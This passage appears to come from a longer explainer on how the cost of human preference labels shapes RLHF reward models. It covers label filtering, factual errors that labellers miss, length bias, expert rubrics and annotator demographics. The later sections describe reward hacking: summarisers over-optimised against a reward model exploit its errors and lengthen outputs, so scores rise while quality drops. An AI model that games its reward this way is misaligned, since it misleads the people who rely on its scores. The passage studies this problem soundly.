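This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The correction removes the model's average bias, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. With 400 human labels and 10,000 model labels, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 960 human labels if the model's labels match the human ones on 90% of the sampled pairs, but only about as precise as one from 410 if they match on 76%. On Reddit summaries, where two people agree only about 72% of the time, a basic correction of this kind would probably save few human labels.

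Researchers can adjust a model's probabilities to match how often people agree with it, then use them as training targets. If people agree with the model on only 75% of the pairs where it is 90% confident, the target for those pairs can be 75%. This corrects overconfidence but not a bias within that group of pairs. If the model is right about short summaries and wrong about long ones, 75% is the wrong target for both. Correcting short and long summaries separately requires more human labels, since an agreement rate estimated from 100 sampled pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points.

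The sample also goes out of date as the summariser's output changes during training, so researchers need human labels on a random sample of the new summaries.

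## How does the cost of labels shape what a preference model learns?

When labels are expensive, researchers tend to collect them on short, everyday texts that are quick to judge, and to allow at most a few minutes per pair. A preference model trained on such labels can overvalue length and confident wording, overlook factual errors, and give misleading scores to texts unlike those it was trained on. These problems usually have other causes too, and spending more does not fix all of them.

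### Which texts get labels

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169. Their main filters, and the reasons they gave, were as follows.

| What they kept | Stated reason | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddits that the general public can understand | Quality | Most specialist subjects |
| Posts of up to 512 tokens | Fitting the post into the model's input | Long documents |
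| Posters' summaries of 24 to 48 tokens | Limiting the effect of length on quality | Very short and very long summaries |
| Posts without certain topics, such as suicide | Quality | Some of the most sensitive posts |

None of these reasons is cost, but the researchers gave cost or limited capacity as the reason for other choices, such as buying one label per pair. They also could not afford to test whether labellers would have been more useful writing summaries than comparing them.

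The filters still kept the labels cheap. A 512-token post has about 400 words, which takes under two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A 5,000-word article would take about 21 minutes and cost about $7 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier, before the labeller had read either summary.

About two-thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. Legal advice made up 1.7%, questions to doctors 0.2% and cooking 0.1%. The researchers took posts from a subreddit where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. The narrow range of topics may explain this, since a summary that ended by asking for advice would have matched most of the posts in its training data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only 26%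 of the time, so a larger model can partly make up for narrow data. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

The larger reward model matched labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, nearly as often as labellers matched each other (66.9%). Always picking the longer summary would have matched them on 62.4%, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model had learned much about news beyond length.

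Testing a model on a new subject costs far less than labelling a new training set. If a lawyer earned $50 an hour and took ten minutes per comparison, 400 test labels on legal posts would cost about $3,300, and a training set as large as the Reddit one would cost about $540,000.

### Factual errors that labellers miss

A factual error affects a label only if the labeller notices it and cares about it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested both conditions on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5, and a second group marked ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, stating something false or misrepresenting the source. Refusals lowered the ratings most. False statements and misrepresentations lowered them much less,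 even though the second group had spotted them.

The researchers then had models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, using instructions hidden from the crowdworkers. They checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more in authoritative texts. In cautious texts they reported more factual errors than in texts with no set tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

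More assertive texts also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Good texts may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not show that tone caused the higher ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

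Pairwise labels might do slightly better than the ratings used in the experiment, because a labeller who sees one summary give a date as May and the other as June has a reason to check the source. The comparison doesn't help when both summaries make the same mistake, or when only one mentions the date. Forum answers have a similar problem. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

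If each of two summaries makes four claims and a labeller takes 15 seconds to check each claim against the post, checking adds two minutes to a comparison and doubles its price from $0.67 to $1.33. A budget of $43,400 would then buy about 32,500 careful labels instead of 65,000 quick ones. In the Reddit project, halving the training data lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so careful labels would have to raise accuracy by more than that to be worthwhile. An ordinary test set might not show the improvement, because its labels come from equally hurried people. A project that pays for careful training labels therefore needs some careful test labels too.

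Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or several annotators per text. Using several annotators helps less if the same confident tone misleads all of them, and giving annotators tools may help more. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, human checking improved the reward model most when annotators had search engines, language models and detailed rules, although the experiment did not separate the effect of each.

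### Turning expert comparisons into scoring criteria

The model that Lv and colleagues trained on expert comparisons of research reports writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each new question. A second language model rates a report on every criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is the rating, from 0 to 1. The rubric writer earns a reward of +1 if the report that the experts preferred gets the higher score, and −1 if it does not.

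For example, suppose that the experts preferred report A to report B.

| | Evidence | Readability | Score if evidence counts three times as much | Score if readability counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Report B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The rubric that favours evidence gets a reward of +1 and the other gets −1, so training moves the rubric writer towards criteria that explain the experts' choices. The total reward also includes a language model's rating of the rubric's quality and a penalty for an invalid format.

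On comparisons held back from training, these rubrics matched the experts' choices better than general rubrics or rubrics from models without this training. They also improved systems that write reports, though language models did the final judging. Once the expert labels are bought, the main cost is computing. Lv and colleagues used 192 processors just to run the judging model during training. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, that would cost about $9,200 a day.

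The rubrics can still have the same gaps as the labels. Reviewers removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts' choices provide little evidence about how heavily to penalise such errors.

### How reward models exaggerate length

Length is easy for a model to measure, and every pair of candidates provides evidence about it. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people and the reward models whether the edited version was better. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits, 66.0% and 76.2%, and reports that the model preferred lengthening edits 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. The model therefore recognised improvements about as well as people did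 when the edits added words, but less well when the edits removed them.

The summariser trained on this reward model's scores wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size. When the results were adjusted for length, people still preferred its summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, so it had learned more than to write longer summaries.

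Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into groups of similar length, then checked whether reinforcement learning raised the scores within each group. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1. If a generator goes from 20% long answers to 80%, its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though its answers score no higher than before at any given length.

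The researchers used the paid WebGPT comparisons, votes on technical Stack Exchange answers, and RLCD, a set of automatically generated chat preferences.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer text won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
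| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT labels, but the reward model trained on them relied on length the most. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where confidence was high, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, even when that was wrong. The WebGPT model may have relied on length more because its training set was small, with under 20,000 labels, as each answer took a long time to check. The Stack Exchange experiment used 100,000 pairs, which cost nothing to label. But the researchers did not vary the number of labels, and the Stack Exchange answers were already near the maximum length, so this explanation is untested.

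In one experiment, a simple rule replaced the reward model and gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. On WebGPT questions, the generator trained with this rule beat its starting version 56% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained with the real reward model. Language models judged the answers and may also favour length, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer on average than those from the generator trained with the rule. The penalty for drifting from the starting version may have led the generator to add description instead of repeating itself.

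Language models also write longer texts when asked for better ones. Oh and colleagues asked eight models to write texts that deserved scores from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o's summaries of Reddit posts, the correlation between target score and length was 0.978, where 1 means that the summary written for the higher score was always longer. The people who compared summaries in the Reddit project cared most about the post's purpose, as described earlier, and almost as much about matching its level of formality (0.594). They slightly disliked words that did not appear in the post (−0.167), whereas GPT-4o used more of them in summaries written for higher scores (0.472). A model asked for a summary that deserves a 5 may exaggerate the features of a good summary, so these figures may not describe the models' ordinary writing. The experiment also does not show that preference training caused the difference.

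More data may reduce the problem. In the 2025 experiment with 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange votes, preference models relied less on length as training continued, but few projects could buy that many labels.

### The price of controlling for length

One remedy is to balance the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter candidates win equally often at each difference in length. Singhal and colleagues also tried adding artificial pairs, which ranked an answer that had lost its original comparison above a winning answer to a different question. These pairs train the model to favour answers that fit the question, and they need no new labels.

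| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation with length | Stack Exchange accuracy | Stack Exchange correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Artificial pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 |

Balancing would discard at least 11% of the WebGPT comparisons, which would have cost about $7,400 at the $3.33 per comparison assumed earlier. Based on the Reddit data, losing that many labels should lower accuracy by well under one point. Accuracy actually fell by nine points, which suggests that the model had learned little from these labels apart from length.

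The balanced Stack Exchange data gave a better result. The generator's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and they beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time, again with language models as judges. Artificial pairs worked about as well on Stack Exchange (58%) but barely shortened the answers. On the RLCD chats, both methods made the generator worse. Length controls seem to work best when the labels contain other patterns that a model can learn, so they cannot fully replace better labels. Length controls can also remove something people want, since a longer answer may be more informative.

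### Who gives the labels

A fixed budget buys more labels where wages are lower, so price can influence whose preferences a model learns. Stiennon and colleagues do not say whether wages affected whom they hired. Of the 21 labellers who answered their optional, anonymous survey, 13 were women, 18 had a university degree and 19 were under 50.

The paper thanks 36 contractors, so about 15 probably did not answer the survey. If those 36 were the whole group, the share of women could have been anywhere from 36% to 78%, and at least half the group must have had a degree. The survey counts people instead of labels, so it does not show whether a few of them produced most of the labels. It also does not link people's answers to their choices, so it cannot show whether graduates, for example, preferred different summaries.

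The researchers trained the labellers and selected them for agreement, so the researchers' own preferences probably mattered more than the labellers' backgrounds. For tasks on which people's values differ more, they recommend involving the groups the model will affect.

Measuring whether groups differ is fairly cheap. With 400 labels from each of six groups, the margin of error on each group's preference rate would be about 5 percentage points, and the labels would cost about $1,600 at $0.67 each. Finding and training suitable people would cost extra, as would collecting enough labels to train a preference model on any differences.

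Readers of research papers can seldom check, even roughly, who supplied the labels and what they were paid. In the review by Mei and colleagues, 29% of papers gave no information about annotators' backgrounds, 65% did not say which platform they recruited from, and only 29% gave any information about pay. Among papers that did describe their annotators, 48% mentioned education, but only 12% mentioned gender and 9% country of residence.

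### When the summariser moves beyond its labels

Reinforcement learning can make a summariser's outputs unlike anything the labellers saw. With the penalty on drift described earlier, Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R = r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the current summariser gives to the summary, $\pi_0$ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

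To test a weaker penalty, the researchers trained a range of summarisers against an earlier reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 labels. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With stronger training, the predicted quality kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They describe one extreme summariser's output as long, poor and full of oddities, though it still gave the rough gist of each post.

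The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the summariser's own outputs, measures drift. It was 14 and 18 for the two final summarisers, compared with about 250 for the extreme one. The result shows that a reward model can be useful near its training data but harmful far from it. Because the final summarisers drifted much less, it does not mean that they were over-optimised.

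Strong optimisation can expose errors in a reward model that random sampling rarely reveals. Suppose that one summary in 5,000 contains an odd phrase that people dislike but the reward model scores very highly. Only about 26 of the 130,000 summaries in a dataset of 65,000 pairs would contain it, so the labels would do little to correct the error. A system that picks the highest-scoring summary would show the phrase about 0.2% of the time when choosing from 8 summaries, 10% when choosing from 512 and 34% when choosing from 2,048. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase common.

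A stronger penalty requires no extra labels, but it prevents some improvements. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT questions, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230 but won only 45% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

The other remedy is to label the new outputs. After training the earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 labels, about 12,000 of which involved summaries from models trained against it. At $0.67 each, the new labels would cost about $11,800. Training the larger summariser by reinforcement learning took 320 processor-days, or about $15,400 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, so a full round of new labels and retraining would cost about $27,000. The cost recurs because each new summariser can exploit different errors in the reward model.

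A reward model's accuracy can fall because its labels are out of date or because the new pairs are harder to judge. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labellers on 70.8% of pairs from the smaller imitation model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the summariser trained with human feedback. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 60% of the pairs from that summariser, so most of the fall was probably because those pairs were harder to judge. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need several people to label some of the same new pairs.
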